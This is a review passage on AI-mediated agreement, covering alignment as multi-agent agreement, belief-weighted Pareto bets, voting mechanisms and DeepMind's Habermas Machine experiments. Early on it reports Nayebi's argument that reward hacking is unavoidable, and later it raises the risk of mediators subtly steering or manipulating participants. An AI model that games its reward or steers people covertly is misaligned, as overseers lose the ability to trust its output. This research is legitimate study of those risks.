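Agreement theory has also been applied to AI alignment. In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2025) asks how long people and capable AI systems would need to coordinate and when the computation is feasible. He builds on Aaronson and Hellman but drops the assumption of a common prior. In a later version, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) treats alignment as approximate agreement among *N* agents, some of them human, on *M* objectives. The AI is therefore one of the parties that must agree, whereas in Direction 23 it helps people agree with one another.

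Nayebi proves a lower bound on the communication this needs. Once there are enough agents or objectives, no amount of computing power or rationality removes this communication requirement. For a committee, this is a reason to agree first on a few objectives that everyone shares, such as avoiding catastrophe, and to leave the rest for later.

Nayebi's other main result applies when there are very many possible situations and the parties can examine only a limited sample. The sample will then include too few of the rare situations with very high losses, and he concludes that reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what people want, is unavoidable somewhere. A committee could therefore agree on every case it examined and still have no view about one that causes a disaster. Nayebi recommends that oversight concentrate on the situations that matter most for safety instead of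 covering everything evenly.

### From fixed weights to a bet

The parties may still disagree after discussion. If they want different things but have the same beliefs, then by Harsanyi's theorem every Pareto optimal plan maximises the expected value of a weighted sum of their utilities. A utility is a number for how much a person values an outcome, and each person's weight is fixed. A plan is Pareto optimal if no other plan would be better for someone without being worse for someone else.

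Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, showed that fixed weights no longer suffice when people have different beliefs. Suppose Alice and Bob choose a plan for a shared system before it observes a signal *o*. A Pareto optimal plan still maximises a weighted sum of two expected utilities, but each person calculates the expectation with their own beliefs. Alice's is an average over the possible signals, and each signal counts in proportion to the probability she gives it, P_A(*o*). The same goes for Bob and P_B(*o*). Once a particular signal has arrived, the system should therefore choose the action that maximises

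*w*_A × P_A(*o*) × (Alice's expected utility given *o*) + *w*_B × P_B(*o*) × (Bob's expected utility given *o*).

Alice's initial weight *w*_A is now multiplied by the probability she gave to what happened, and Bob's is multiplied by the probability he gave. If they start with equal weights and the system receives a signal that Alice thought 90% likely and Bob thought 10% likely, the weights become 0.45 and 0.05, or 9 to 1. A second, independent signal with the same predictions would make them 81 to 1. If Alice and Bob had made the same predictions, their weights would have changed by the same factor and the ratio would have stayed the same, as in Harsanyi's result.

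Critch and Russell illustrate this with a robot that divides a cake. Alice and Bob each value a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. Neither cares about the colour. If the robot cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer the second plan, which is a bet on the colour. No fixed weights can produce it. If Alice's share of the weight is below a third, the robot gives the whole cake to Bob whatever the colour. If her share is above two thirds, it gives the whole cake to Alice, and if her share is in between, it cuts the cake in half.

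The plan also connects to Hellman's proof that people's priors are further apart than a given amount exactly when there is a bet from which they all expect to gain more than that amount. The bets in a plan of this kind depend on the disagreement that remains after good moderation.

Overseers may not want such a plan, even though it is Pareto optimal. Alice and Bob both expect 27, but they cannot both be right about the cake. Whatever its colour, the bet produces a total of 30, while sharing would have produced 40. Someone who thought red and green equally likely would expect each of them to get 15. The bet is Pareto optimal because the definition uses each person's own beliefs to calculate what they expect to get, even when those beliefs contradict each other.

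Extinction risk makes the problem worse. Suppose two companies share an AI system and start with equal weights. The confident company says there is a 1% chance of a serious accident each year, and the cautious company says 10%. Each year without an accident multiplies the confident company's relative weight by 0.99/0.90, or 1.1, so after ten such years it has about 2.6 times the weight of the other. An accident would multiply the cautious company's relative weight by 10, which would compensate it for the influence it lost in the safe years. But if the accident kills everyone, the company can't use that added weight.

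The shift has some justification, because quiet years are evidence that the confident company was right. A committee could still adopt limits that are not part of the mathematics, such as letting the cautious company keep a veto over dangerous actions whatever its weight.

### Keeping the loser in, and keeping everyone honest

Bob gets nothing once a red cake appears. He accepted the plan because he was confident the cake would be green, but that no longer gives him a reason to stay. If he can leave and get something worth 10 elsewhere, he will. Critch and Russell recognise this and write that their approach could help negotiations provided the parties stay willing to honour the contract after its bets are settled. They leave it to future work to model people who keep some control over the system once it exists. Their theorem therefore does not cover stakeholders who can leave, and these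 are the people Direction 24 is meant to keep together.

A smaller bet might persuade Bob to stay. Suppose the robot sees the colour and then tosses a fair coin to decide whether to share the cake or give it all to the winner. If Bob must decide before the toss whether to stay, staying is worth half of 20, or 10, which matches what he could get by leaving. Before the cake appears, each person expects 0.9 × 25 + 0.1 × 10 = 23.5. This is less than the 27 they would expect from the full bet but more than the 20 from always sharing, and neither would gain by leaving after an unfavourable colour. For real stakeholders, the committee would have to estimate what each could get by leaving, and a company close to building its own system could demand a great deal.

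Betting also gives people a reason to hide information. Suppose Bob secretly learns that the cake is green. If he tells Alice, they no longer disagree, and they share the cake and get 20 each. If he keeps quiet and lets her sign the contract, he gets 30. The same incentive would apply to a company that has seen an alarming test result and expects its partners to bet on a year without incidents. Critch and Russell suggest that stakeholders might share information in return for adjustments to their weights, but they do not work out how.

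A sequel, *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (2018), by Nishant Desai, Critch and Russell, turns the theorem into a working agent using a trick from the earlier paper. The programmer imagines that a weighted coin toss has picked either Alice or Bob, and that the chosen person's picture of the world is true and their utilities are the ones to serve. The agent never sees the coin, but its observations make one result look more likely, which has the same effect as shifting the weights. Serving two people then becomes serving one imaginary person under uncertainty, a problem planning software already handles. The three tested their agent in a simple simulated environment, and their work shows that a machine can carry out the bargain, but not that people would accept it or keep to it.

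### Paying people to report honestly

A system can weigh people's interests only if it knows what those interests are. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, which ARCHES offers as a model for honest reporting, works for joint decisions as well as auctions. Everyone states what each option is worth to them, and the option with the highest total wins. Each person then pays the difference between the value the others would have got if that person had not taken part and the value the others get from the winning option.

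Suppose three companies are deciding whether to launch a shared system now or delay it. Launching is worth $4 million to Beta and $3 million to Gamma, and would cost Alpha $6 million. Launching has a net value of $1 million, so they launch. Without Beta, the decision would be to delay, and Alpha and Gamma would together be $3 million better off, so Beta pays $3 million. Gamma pays $2 million by the same reasoning. Alpha does not change the result, so it pays nothing. If launching were worth only $2 million to Beta, it could still get the launch by claiming $4 million, but it would pay $3 million for something worth $2 million.

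The companies could defeat this incentive to be honest by colluding. Suppose launching is worth only 2 each to Beta and Gamma, so the committee ought to delay. If both claim 10, the launch wins, and it would still win if either of them dropped out. Neither has changed the result alone, so neither pays anything, yet together they have overridden Alpha's objection. People also do not always follow the honest strategy even when it is best for them. In 1987, John Kagel, Ronald Harstad and Dan Levin reported that laboratory volunteers in a simpler auction, where honest bidding was also the best strategy, tended to bid more than the item was worth to them.

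In the honest case, Alpha pays nothing but also gets no compensation for the 6 it loses, so it may leave and build its own system. If the committee gave Alpha the 5 that the others paid, Alpha could profit by changing what it reports, so the payments usually have to go outside the group.

The mechanism also collects the wrong information for Direction 23. It assumes that each company knows what a launch is worth to it. If Alpha objects because of a test result that would alarm the others too, the mechanism passes on Alpha's bid but not the result. Beta and Gamma may then bid honestly, outbid Alpha, and launch a system that all three would have delayed if they had all seen the result.

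### Learning what several people want from what they do

Companies and governments might be unwilling to pay for votes on safety, and without payments it is much harder to get people to vote honestly. A theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard implies that if a fixed rule can lead to three or more outcomes, and always gives everyone a strategy that is best whatever the others do, then one person must be able to dictate the outcome.

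Arnaud Fickinger, Simon Zhuang, Critch, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Russell looked for a way around this in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games: Definition and Collegial Mechanisms* (2020). In an assistance game, an AI system tries to help a person while learning what they want by watching them. In the multi-principal version, it helps several people who may want different things. These people first do some work for themselves, which shows the system what they value, and the system then acts to maximise the sum of their utilities.

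A person could mislead the system by working on something other than what they most want, but they would lose some of their own output. Suppose lying loses someone *c* on each of *m* tasks they do themselves and gains them *g* on each of *n* tasks the system does later. They do better by being honest as long as *mc* is larger than *ng*. Fickinger and colleagues proved more generally that if people obtain a large enough fraction of the reward through their own work, everyone does best by showing their real preferences. No one has to be a dictator, and the system can still choose among many outcomes.

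A powerful system would do most of the work itself, which weakens this protection when misleading the system would do the most damage. As *n* grows relative to *m*, participants lose very little by briefly displaying false preferences, and doing so could influence everything the system does afterwards. The model also treats the participants as a fixed group, so it does not show whether someone who dislikes the outcome would leave. It is a theory of how rational people would behave, not an experiment on real people.

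### Representing opinions in proportion

All these methods choose among options already listed. *Generative Social Choice* (Sara Fish and colleagues, first released in 2023) presents a method for written opinions, where the number of possible statements is practically unlimited. It combines voting theory with a language model that writes statements and predicts how much each person would agree with them. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026), a report on a platform where AI agents deliberate for their users, credits this work with providing a theoretical foundation for AI mediation.

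The method produces a set of statements rather than a single compromise. If 100 people are to be represented by five statements, each statement should represent 20 of them. The method guarantees that if any 20 people would all rate the same statement at or above a given level, at least one of them is assigned a statement that they rate at or above that level. This holds even if the other 80 people disagree with them.

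To achieve this, the system finds the statement whose 20th-keenest supporter rates it highest. It assigns that statement to its 20 keenest supporters, sets them aside and repeats the search among the rest. To see why this works, suppose 20 people all share a better statement. When the first of them was set aside, all 20 were still available, so the system could have chosen their statement. The statement it chose instead must have satisfied its 20 supporters at least as well, including the person set aside, who therefore has no complaint.

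The proof assumes that the language model finds the best statement every time and predicts everyone's ratings correctly. Real models only approximate this, so Fish and colleagues also tried the process with survey participants in the United States, on the question of how far chatbots should adapt to individual users. Of 100 participants, 93 said the five statements represented them "mostly" or "perfectly". This is much better evidence about people than a proof or a simulation, but the participants were members of the public who had no shared system to run and nothing to lose by disagreeing.

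Proportional representation addresses the fairness benefit in ARCHES more directly than the safety benefits. It protects groups according to their size, but a warning does not become more accurate when more people share it. In a committee of 100 with five statements, three engineers who have seen a dangerous fault are too few to be guaranteed a statement that serves them well. If they persuade 17 colleagues, they are guaranteed one, but the committee still has to decide whether to launch. DeepMind's mediator goes further in one respect, using a voting rule to choose a single statement for the whole group.

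## DeepMind's experiments with an AI mediator

DeepMind's mediator, the Habermas Machine, was developed from a system that several of its makers had built two years earlier. Both systems write a short text for a group of people who disagree, and choose the text by predicting how each person would react. The research on the later system involved 5,734 people and measured agreement in several ways, but it did not measure whether the groups were right.

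### The 2022 forerunner

Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, fine-tuned a language model to please a group, whereas developers often fine-tune for one typical user. Fine-tuning means training a model further for a particular purpose. Volunteers wrote their opinions on moral and political questions, such as whether Britain should renationalise its railways. The model drafted consensus statements from those opinions, and the volunteers rated the drafts. The researchers used the ratings to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how much a given person would agree with a given draft. The finished system could write several drafts and return the one with the most predicted support.

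"Most support" can mean different things. Suppose four of five people would rate draft A 7 out of 7 and the fifth would rate it 1, while all five would rate draft B 5. A utilitarian rule picks the draft with the highest average score, which is A (5.8 against 5). A Rawlsian rule, named after the philosopher John Rawls, picks the draft with the highest score from its least satisfied person, which is B (5 against 1). Bakker and colleagues used the utilitarian rule for their main system and found that the Rawlsian one gave similar results. Their drafts probably seldom differed as sharply as A and B.

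Participants preferred the system's statements to those of a language model given only written instructions more than 70% of the time. The system also did better than a fine-tuned model without the final ranking step, so predicting people's reactions helped beyond good writing alone. Its statements beat the best of the participants' own opinions more than 65% of the time, but this was an easy comparison because the participants had been stating their views, not looking for a compromise.

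In another test, Bakker and colleagues secretly left out some members' opinions. Those members were more likely to dissent from the resulting statements. The statements therefore depended on what individuals had written and were not just bland text anyone would accept. This also gives a committee some protection, since a member whose opinion the mediator omits is more likely to object.

### How the Habermas Machine works

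Tessler, Bakker and colleagues built a full procedure around this idea and reported the results in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (*Science*, 2024). They named the system after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who they say proposed that rational people would come to agree if they deliberated under ideal conditions. The system acts as a "caucus mediator", meeting each party privately before making a proposal to all of them.

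Groups of about five people living in the United Kingdom discussed three questions in roughly an hour. They knew that an algorithm wrote the group statements. Each question went through six steps:

1. Each person privately writes an opinion, usually with reasons. They have five minutes, and the average length was 65 words.
2. The machine produces several group statements from these opinions.
3. Each person rates and ranks the statements, and a voting rule picks the winner.
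4. Each person privately writes a critique of the winner.
5. The machine uses the critiques to produce revised statements, and the group ranks those too.
6. Each person chooses between the first winner and the revised one.

The AI mediator runs a simulated election before anyone sees a statement. A fine-tuned version of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, writes 16 candidate statements. A much smaller reward model, trained on earlier participants' rankings, then scores every candidate for each member, based on what that member wrote. If one candidate scores *d* higher than another, the predicted chance that the member prefers it is 1/(1 + e^−*d*), which is 50% when the scores are equal and about 73% when *d* is 1.

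The scores give a predicted ranking for each member, and a voting rule combines these rankings to pick a winner. In the main experiments the machine repeated this process several times, and the participants' actual vote was among the winners of these simulated elections. The reward model is also a rough model of a committee, as in Direction 22, though it predicts how people react to a text, not how they influence one another.

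Rankings replaced the averages used in 2022. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) explain that averaging rests on the questionable assumption that the strength of different people's preferences can be compared. Averaging may also reward people who exaggerate, whereas in a ranking, a person who detests a statement can do no more than put it last.

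Tessler and colleagues later found that the simulated election contributed most to the group's approval. Their fine-tuned system also seemed to perform better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer model that they had instructed but not fine-tuned. Both models are now several generations old, so the comparison may not hold for current ones.

### A small election

The voting rule is the Schulze method, which compares the candidate statements two at a time. Suppose five people are discussing whether to lower the voting age to 16. Statement A would lower it for all elections, statement B only for local elections, and statement C would keep it at 18.

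| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann and Ben | A | B | C |
| Cara | B | A | C |
| Dan and Eve | C | B | A |

Cara, Dan and Eve prefer B to A, and Ann, Ben and Cara prefer B to C. B wins because it beats each rival by 3 to 2. If only first choices counted, B would come last with one vote. The method can therefore select a compromise that few people like best.

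Sometimes no candidate beats all the others. In a group of nine, for example, A might beat B by 6 to 3, B might beat C by 7 to 2, and C might beat A by 5 to 4. The Schulze method then also considers chains of victories, each as strong as its narrowest win. C beats A directly with 5 votes, but A beats C through B with a strength of 6, so A ranks above C. A also beats B directly with 6 votes, while B's chain to A through C has a strength of only 5, so A ranks above B too and wins.

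The method also prevents near-identical statements from splitting the vote, which matters when one language model has written all 16 candidates.

A wrong prediction can change the result. If the reward model wrongly predicts that Cara prefers A to B, A beats both B and C by 3 to 2 and wins the simulated election. B may never reach the group, in which case the participants cannot vote for it. Tessler, Evans and colleagues warn that such mistakes may be more common for people who write in non-standard English or find it hard to express their views. Those people would then lose influence even though the rule counts everyone equally.

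Like proportional representation, the rule gives no extra weight to people who know more. If Dan prefers C because of a study the others have not seen, the study can change their minds only if he describes it and the machine includes it in a statement.

### The contest with human mediators

To compare the machine with people, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and randomly made one member of each group the mediator. The mediators were trained amateurs who received instructions on how to write a good group statement and a bonus each time the group preferred theirs. The other members saw one statement from their mediator and one from the machine, without a critique stage. They preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time, a modest lead over the human's 44%.

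The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, and length affected people's judgements, but participants still endorsed the machine's statements more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. A separate panel of 155 people rated the machine's statements as clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view. The panel's ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. Tessler and colleagues still list perceived fairness among the machine's advantages in their opening summary, perhaps because the panel was less likely to think that the machine's statements expressed the writer's own opinion.

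The experiment does not show how the machine compares with professional mediators. Tessler and colleagues emphasize its speed and its potential to serve larger groups more than that comparison. The machine wrote a statement in seconds, while the human mediators took several minutes.

In three further sets of groups, with 1,692 participants in total, people preferred the revised statement to the original 64% to 68% of the time. To check whether people liked the revisions only because they had worked on them, the researchers had 50 more groups write critiques, then compare revisions based on those critiques with statements a machine had generated without them. The groups still ranked the revisions higher, so the critiques had improved the text.

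### How far people changed their minds

People can endorse a text without changing their minds, so Tessler and colleagues also asked participants for their position on each question before and after the session. They measured group agreement as the difference between the percentages of members on the two sides, so a group that splits 3 to 2 scores 20 points and a unanimous group scores 100.

Agreement rose by about eight points on average across the three sets of groups. In a group of five where nobody is neutral, one person who switches to the majority adds 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to about one such switch in every five discussions. In the first set, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

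The participants' own reports suggest something similar. They said their view had moved closer to the group's after 30% of rounds and had not changed after 60%. Yet in two-thirds of rounds they chose the final group statement over their original opinion as the better expression of their current view. Some may simply have found that the machine's statement expressed their view better than their own had.

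Tessler and colleagues also tested whether reading other people's opinions would produce the same movement without a mediator. In another 75 groups, members read and rated one another's opinions instead of group statements, and agreement did not change. These groups also wrote no critiques, but that probably does not explain the difference, because groups in the contest with human mediators wrote none either and still converged. They converged to a similar degree even in rounds that the human mediator won. This exploratory result suggests that private mediation can bring people together whether a person or a machine writes the text.

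The comparison does not show that the AI mediator works better than conversation, because people in the opinion-reading groups could not reply to one another. It also does not show why people changed their views. Participants who endorsed the final statement more strongly were more influenced by the others' initial views. They may have found good reasons in the statement, or they may have adopted a well-written position out of groupthink, because it seemed to be what the group thought.

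### What happened to minority views

A mediator that seeks broad approval could just restate the majority's view. To see whether the AI mediator did this, Tessler and colleagues used software that represents the meaning of a text as numbers to place every opinion and statement on a line from "disagree" to "agree". They then calculated what mixture of majority and minority opinions would produce each statement's position on that line.

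If the majority's opinions are at +1 on this line and the minority's are at −1, a minority weight of 0.29 puts the statement at 0.71 − 0.29 = 0.42. Minorities had that weight in the first statements, which matched their average share of the groups, 29%. The critiques raised their weight to 0.36 in the revised statements, which would move the statement in this example to 0.28, closer to the minority.

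The measure is rough, since an opinion's place on the line accounted for only 41% of the variation in the positions people reported. It also shows only which side a statement leans towards, so a statement could lean towards the minority and still leave out why the minority objects.

In rounds that began with a disagreement, participants moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of these rounds, and the minority grew in 20% to 26%. Tessler and colleagues found no sign that people moved towards the majority because more of the statements they saw leaned that way. They take this as evidence that the content of the statements mattered more than repeated exposure to one side.

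The political questions in the study had no known answers, so the results cannot show whether well-founded objections survived better than poor ones.

### The virtual citizens' assembly

Most participants came from an online platform for paid tasks. To test the machine on a group more typical of the public, Tessler and colleagues worked with the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that recruits for citizens' assemblies. It selected a sample of 200 people that matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. They met online for an hour a week over three weeks in April and May 2023. Every group discussed the same nine questions, and agreement rose, as it had in the other groups.

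Because all the groups had the same questions, the researchers could see whether separate groups moved in the same direction. They found some evidence of this on five questions:

| Proposal | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Try to reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
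| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence was strong for prisons and asylum and weaker for the other three. Views on Brexit did not change. Opposition to free childcare from birth rose from 33% to 41%, but the increase could have been due to chance.

Good arguments may well move separate groups the same way, but so could a slant in the statements written by the machine they all used. Tessler and colleagues checked whether groups moved further towards a proposal when more of their statements leaned in its favour, and found no significant link. This is some evidence against an obvious political slant, but it doesn't rule out subtler steering, such as the machine wording some arguments more persuasively than others. No comparison group discussed the nine questions without the machine, so we can't tell from the assembly what caused the shifts.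 On asylum, the shift turned a minority into a narrow majority, which could change what a real assembly recommends.

### What the experiments left out

The Habermas Machine cannot check facts, keep a discussion on topic or moderate it. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that it may turn ill-informed opinions into an ill-informed statement. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024), a proposal for describing and assessing democratic uses of AI, makes the same point in an example description of the machine, and describes it as a tool for finding common ground among people who are already informed. The experiments did little to inform participants. Even the virtual assembly omitted the fact-finding and expert testimony that citizens' assemblies normally include.

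Tessler and colleagues reply that other democratic processes share this weakness, and that organisers should make the machine part of a larger process. In their 2026 paper, Tessler, Evans and colleagues suggest an AI assistant that could use a set of trusted sources to answer people's questions, or help people test their assumptions before the group meets. They also warn that an assistant that builds rapport with people has more opportunity to manipulate them, and that one that selects the facts could silence a minority. Nobody had tested such an assistant as part of the machine. It would also help only with published information, not with a test result that a company has kept private.

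The groups' decisions did not bind anyone, and participants who disliked the result had no rival project to go back to. The experiments therefore cannot show whether a dissatisfied party would keep cooperating, which is the main concern of Direction 24.

Low stakes also gave people little reason to be dishonest. In the election above, Ann and Ben could dishonestly rank the compromise, B, last. C would then beat B by 4 to 1, while B would still beat A, and A would still beat C, each by 3 to 2. Under the Schulze method, A and C would tie for first place. If a coin toss broke the tie, Ann and Ben would have given up their second choice for an even chance of their first or their last. They might take that gamble if they cared enough about A. They could also try to influence the simulated election by writing a misleading opinion.

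Tessler, Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the machine assumes people are sincere. They think users might learn to manipulate it with practice, and call for researchers to try to do so. They also leave open whether people would deliberate in good faith when the political stakes are real.

The questions were about British public policy, not the oversight of AI. The researchers wrote 175 examples, had a language model generate 10,000 more, and kept about 5,500 after removing those that might provoke offensive comments. *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (Palomo Hernández, 2025) notes that the examples included a question on whether horoscopes are good for people but none on, for instance, regulating large technology companies.

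### Agreement as a goal

Several critics argue that the machine is designed for the wrong goal. Palomo Hernández objects that its design makes agreement necessary, because the process always ends with a group statement and never with a finding that people's positions can't be reconciled. He also thinks DeepMind misread Habermas. In his account, Habermas wanted people to enter a discussion open to agreement, but accepted that they might not reach it and that any result should remain open to challenge. Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, add that such tools push aside the conflicts and organised groups on which democratic politics depends.

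Volpe (2025), in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, is more sympathetic and thinks AI can benefit deliberation. He still questions what kind of agreement a consensus generator produces, whether it is morally inclusive, and what idea of rationality it implies. He connects these questions to people's practical autonomy, their ability to decide for themselves how to act.

Tessler and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism in the *Science* paper. They wrote that a group statement can describe a range of opinions, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of their remaining disagreement. In a 2026 paper, Tessler, Evans and colleagues define common ground as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, even if they do not deeply believe it. A statement that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another would count as common ground under this definition. The group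 could then vote or negotiate on the points it disagrees about.

This answers the claim that the mediator must hide disagreement. But the researchers trained it to write statements that people approve of, so it will describe a disagreement clearly only if people tend to approve of statements that do. They could have tested this by asking readers to identify what the group still disputed from each statement. For a safety committee, a statement that records the dispute would be much more useful than a smoother one, because an open dispute can make the members wait, as in Critch's example.

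### Participants who never meet

People in a Habermas Machine group do not argue with one another. According to Palomo Hernández, they take part four times, twice to write and twice to evaluate, always alone. He thinks this rules out deliberation from the start, because people cannot defend their opinions to one another or test anyone else's. He attributes any change of mind to a text that an algorithm predicted they would accept, not to an exchange of arguments. Oleart and Palomo Hernández call the result "deliberation without citizens". A commentary in Communications of the ACM accepts the experiments' statistics but finds the view of deliberation behind them too simple.

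Tessler and colleagues see advantages in keeping participants apart, because nobody can dominate the discussion and people may be more candid when others are not watching. They accept that participants lose non-verbal cues and the chance to build relationships. In surveys after the sessions, participants mostly felt that they had influenced the result, often reported learning about other views and almost never felt unwanted pressure. The surveys are evidence against obvious coercion, but people may not notice subtle steering.

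Participants usually justified their opinions, and the machine could include those justifications in a statement, so Palomo Hernández overstates the case if he means that no reasons pass between participants. But participants could not ask where a claim came from or how strong the evidence was, so they could not tell whether two similar opinions rested on separate evidence.

Tessler, Evans and colleagues also concede that a policy everyone supports in principle may fail in practice if the parties do not trust one another. They leave open whether people need personal contact to reach a good proposal and carry it out. Rival AI companies would need that trust more than strangers on an online platform, since each company depends on the others to keep their promises.

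### Who controls the mediator

The critics also question what authority the machine's results have. Palomo Hernández objects that a language model and a few researchers chose the topics, and that participants could not challenge the procedure. He acknowledges that people could use the machine on topics they chose themselves, so his objection about topics applies more to the experiments than to the tool.

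His objection to Google's role is harder to answer. He suspects that publicity about a socially useful AI system makes people less worried about AI and less inclined to demand regulation, which would suit Google. Critch had hoped that progress on joint decision-making would instead make demands on AI companies harder to dismiss. There is little evidence for either effect. But if Google were one of several companies sharing control of a powerful system, the others would have good reason to distrust a mediator that Google had trained.

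Tessler, Evans and colleagues leave open who should train or run the mediator. They propose that it show participants how it predicts they would rank the statements, so that they can correct mistakes. In the election above, Cara could then point out that she prefers B. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), which reviews the criticisms, concludes that endorsement is not enough and that people must be able to trace, contest and change how a system represents their contributions. These protections would help with honest errors, but rival institutions would probably also want to inspect the models or choose a mediator that none of them had built.

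### What its makers want it for

The *Science* paper suggests using the machine wherever a group has to agree on a text, including in contracts, jury deliberations, diplomatic negotiations and citizens' assemblies. In 2026, Tessler, Evans and colleagues specified that its statements are proposals for people to criticise, change, and accept or reject, and that they do not intend it to produce binding policies on its own.

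They expect some of the machine's most practical uses to be in universities, neighbourhood associations and school boards. They also suggest using it for online debate and to expand existing public consultations. More speculatively, they imagine several states using it to negotiate international regulations, perhaps only in the early stages and only if all of them agree beforehand. This is the closest they come to the scenarios in ARCHES. They do not mention preventing AI catastrophes as a purpose.

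DeepMind's paper raises the problem of overseeing AI in a different form. The researchers hope the mediator will serve groups of hundreds or thousands, but they have tested it only on groups of about five. With 1,000 opinions, it would be hard to check whether a statement was faithful to them or included views the mediator had invented. The mediator might also win approval with short, bland statements that commit nobody to anything.

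Their most promising solution is to divide the group. A thousand people would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and the machine would write a statement for each table. It would then combine these into ten statements, and those ten into one. People could inspect the text at every stage, which would make mistakes easier to find. But a warning from one person at one table could be lost in any of the three rounds of summarising, since the machine would each time choose the text it predicted most people would like.

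## Experiments on live discussion: accuracy, agreement and steering

People in a live discussion can question one another directly, unlike those in the Habermas Machine experiments. An AI facilitator, which intervenes while people talk, might help them share what each knows. It might also just hurry them into agreement, or change what they decide. Researchers have looked for all these effects, mostly in groups of three strangers typing to each other for a few minutes.

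*Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment that tried to improve conversations by getting people to listen to each other. In October 2022, the researchers paired Americans who disagreed about gun laws. In some pairs, one person received suggestions from GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, for rewording messages more politely or acknowledging the other person's view. People accepted two-thirds of the suggestions. Their partners rated the conversation about 4 percentage points higher and became somewhat more willing to respect opponents' views. Positions on gun policy moved no more than in conversations without the assistant, and the benefits had disappeared at a follow-up nearly three months later. The researchers did not test whether anyone's beliefs became more accurate.

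### A task with a right answer

Groups usually do badly at hidden-profile tasks, which require combining facts that members hold separately, because they spend more time on information everyone has than on information only one person has. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI facilitator could help.

Each group of three had to choose the best of three candidates for a professorship. The candidates had ratings of average, good or exceptional on ten attributes, and the right choice was the one with the most exceptional ratings. Everyone saw four of the attributes. Each member also saw two that the others did not. If we call the members Maria, Omar and Jill, the exceptional ratings were distributed like this:

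| Who saw the ratings | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Only Maria | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Only Omar | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Only Jill | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Candidate A is the right choice, but before the discussion Maria's information favours A, Omar's favours B and Jill's favours C. Sharing only part of the information can make things worse. If Omar and Jill told each other everything while Maria kept quiet, A would look like the worst choice, with two exceptional ratings against three each for B and C.

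The groups talked by text for at least five minutes, and then each member chose a candidate. All three members received a bonus if they all chose A.

### How the facilitator worked

Córdova and colleagues randomly divided 138 groups into three equal sets. One set had no facilitator, one had a shared facilitator that wrote to the whole group, and in the last set each member had a private facilitator whose messages nobody else saw. The facilitators ran on GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, and could intervene in three ways:

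- A summary listed the ratings that people had mentioned so far. It was most likely when the group was discussing several attributes at once or asked what it had covered.
- A nudge encouraged someone who had been silent or vague to contribute.
- A devil's advocate message made the case for another candidate when the group agreed quickly without considering alternatives.

The software checked for new messages every ten seconds. When it found one, GPT-5 scored each intervention from 0 to 100 for how helpful it would be at that moment, with lower scores for anything the facilitator had done recently. If the highest score was above 70, GPT-5 wrote a message of that type in fewer than 75 words. If somebody posted while GPT-5 was writing, the software discarded the message and started again from the updated conversation.

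The facilitator did not have the candidates' ratings, so it could not work out the answer until people mentioned them. But its instructions listed which attributes each member knew about, so it could, for example, prompt Omar to talk about research funding. A facilitator for real overseers would rarely know who holds the crucial fact, although job titles would give it some idea. The summaries also suited the task unusually well because they counted exceptional ratings, which was how to find the right candidate.

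### More correct, and also more agreed

Without a facilitator, 32.6% of the groups unanimously chose the right candidate, compared with 56.5% with either kind of facilitator. The odds of success were about 2.7 times as high with a facilitator, but with 46 groups in each set, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 6.3.

Córdova and colleagues counted a group as correct only if all three members chose A, so their measure combines accuracy with agreement. They also report how much more often the facilitated groups were unanimous, whether right or wrong. Those odds ratios imply the following numbers of groups:

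| | Unanimous and right | Unanimous and wrong | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| No facilitator | 15 | 8 | 23 |
| Private facilitators | 26 | 11 | 9 |
| Shared facilitator | 26 | 12 | 8 |

Facilitation greatly reduced the number of split groups. Most of the additional unanimous groups were right, which would be unlikely if the facilitator had only pushed people to agree on something. But unanimity was about as reliable a sign of a right answer either way, since 65% of unanimous groups were right without a facilitator, and 70% and 68% with one. If many of the split groups had two votes for A, the facilitator may mainly have persuaded the last member.

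The effect on information sharing depended on the type of facilitator. Groups without a facilitator mentioned on average 1.7 of the six privately held ratings for A. Groups with a shared facilitator mentioned 2.3, a statistically significant increase. Groups with private facilitators mentioned 1.9, a difference from unaided groups that could easily be due to chance. However, they repeated only about half as often as unaided groups the information that everyone already had.

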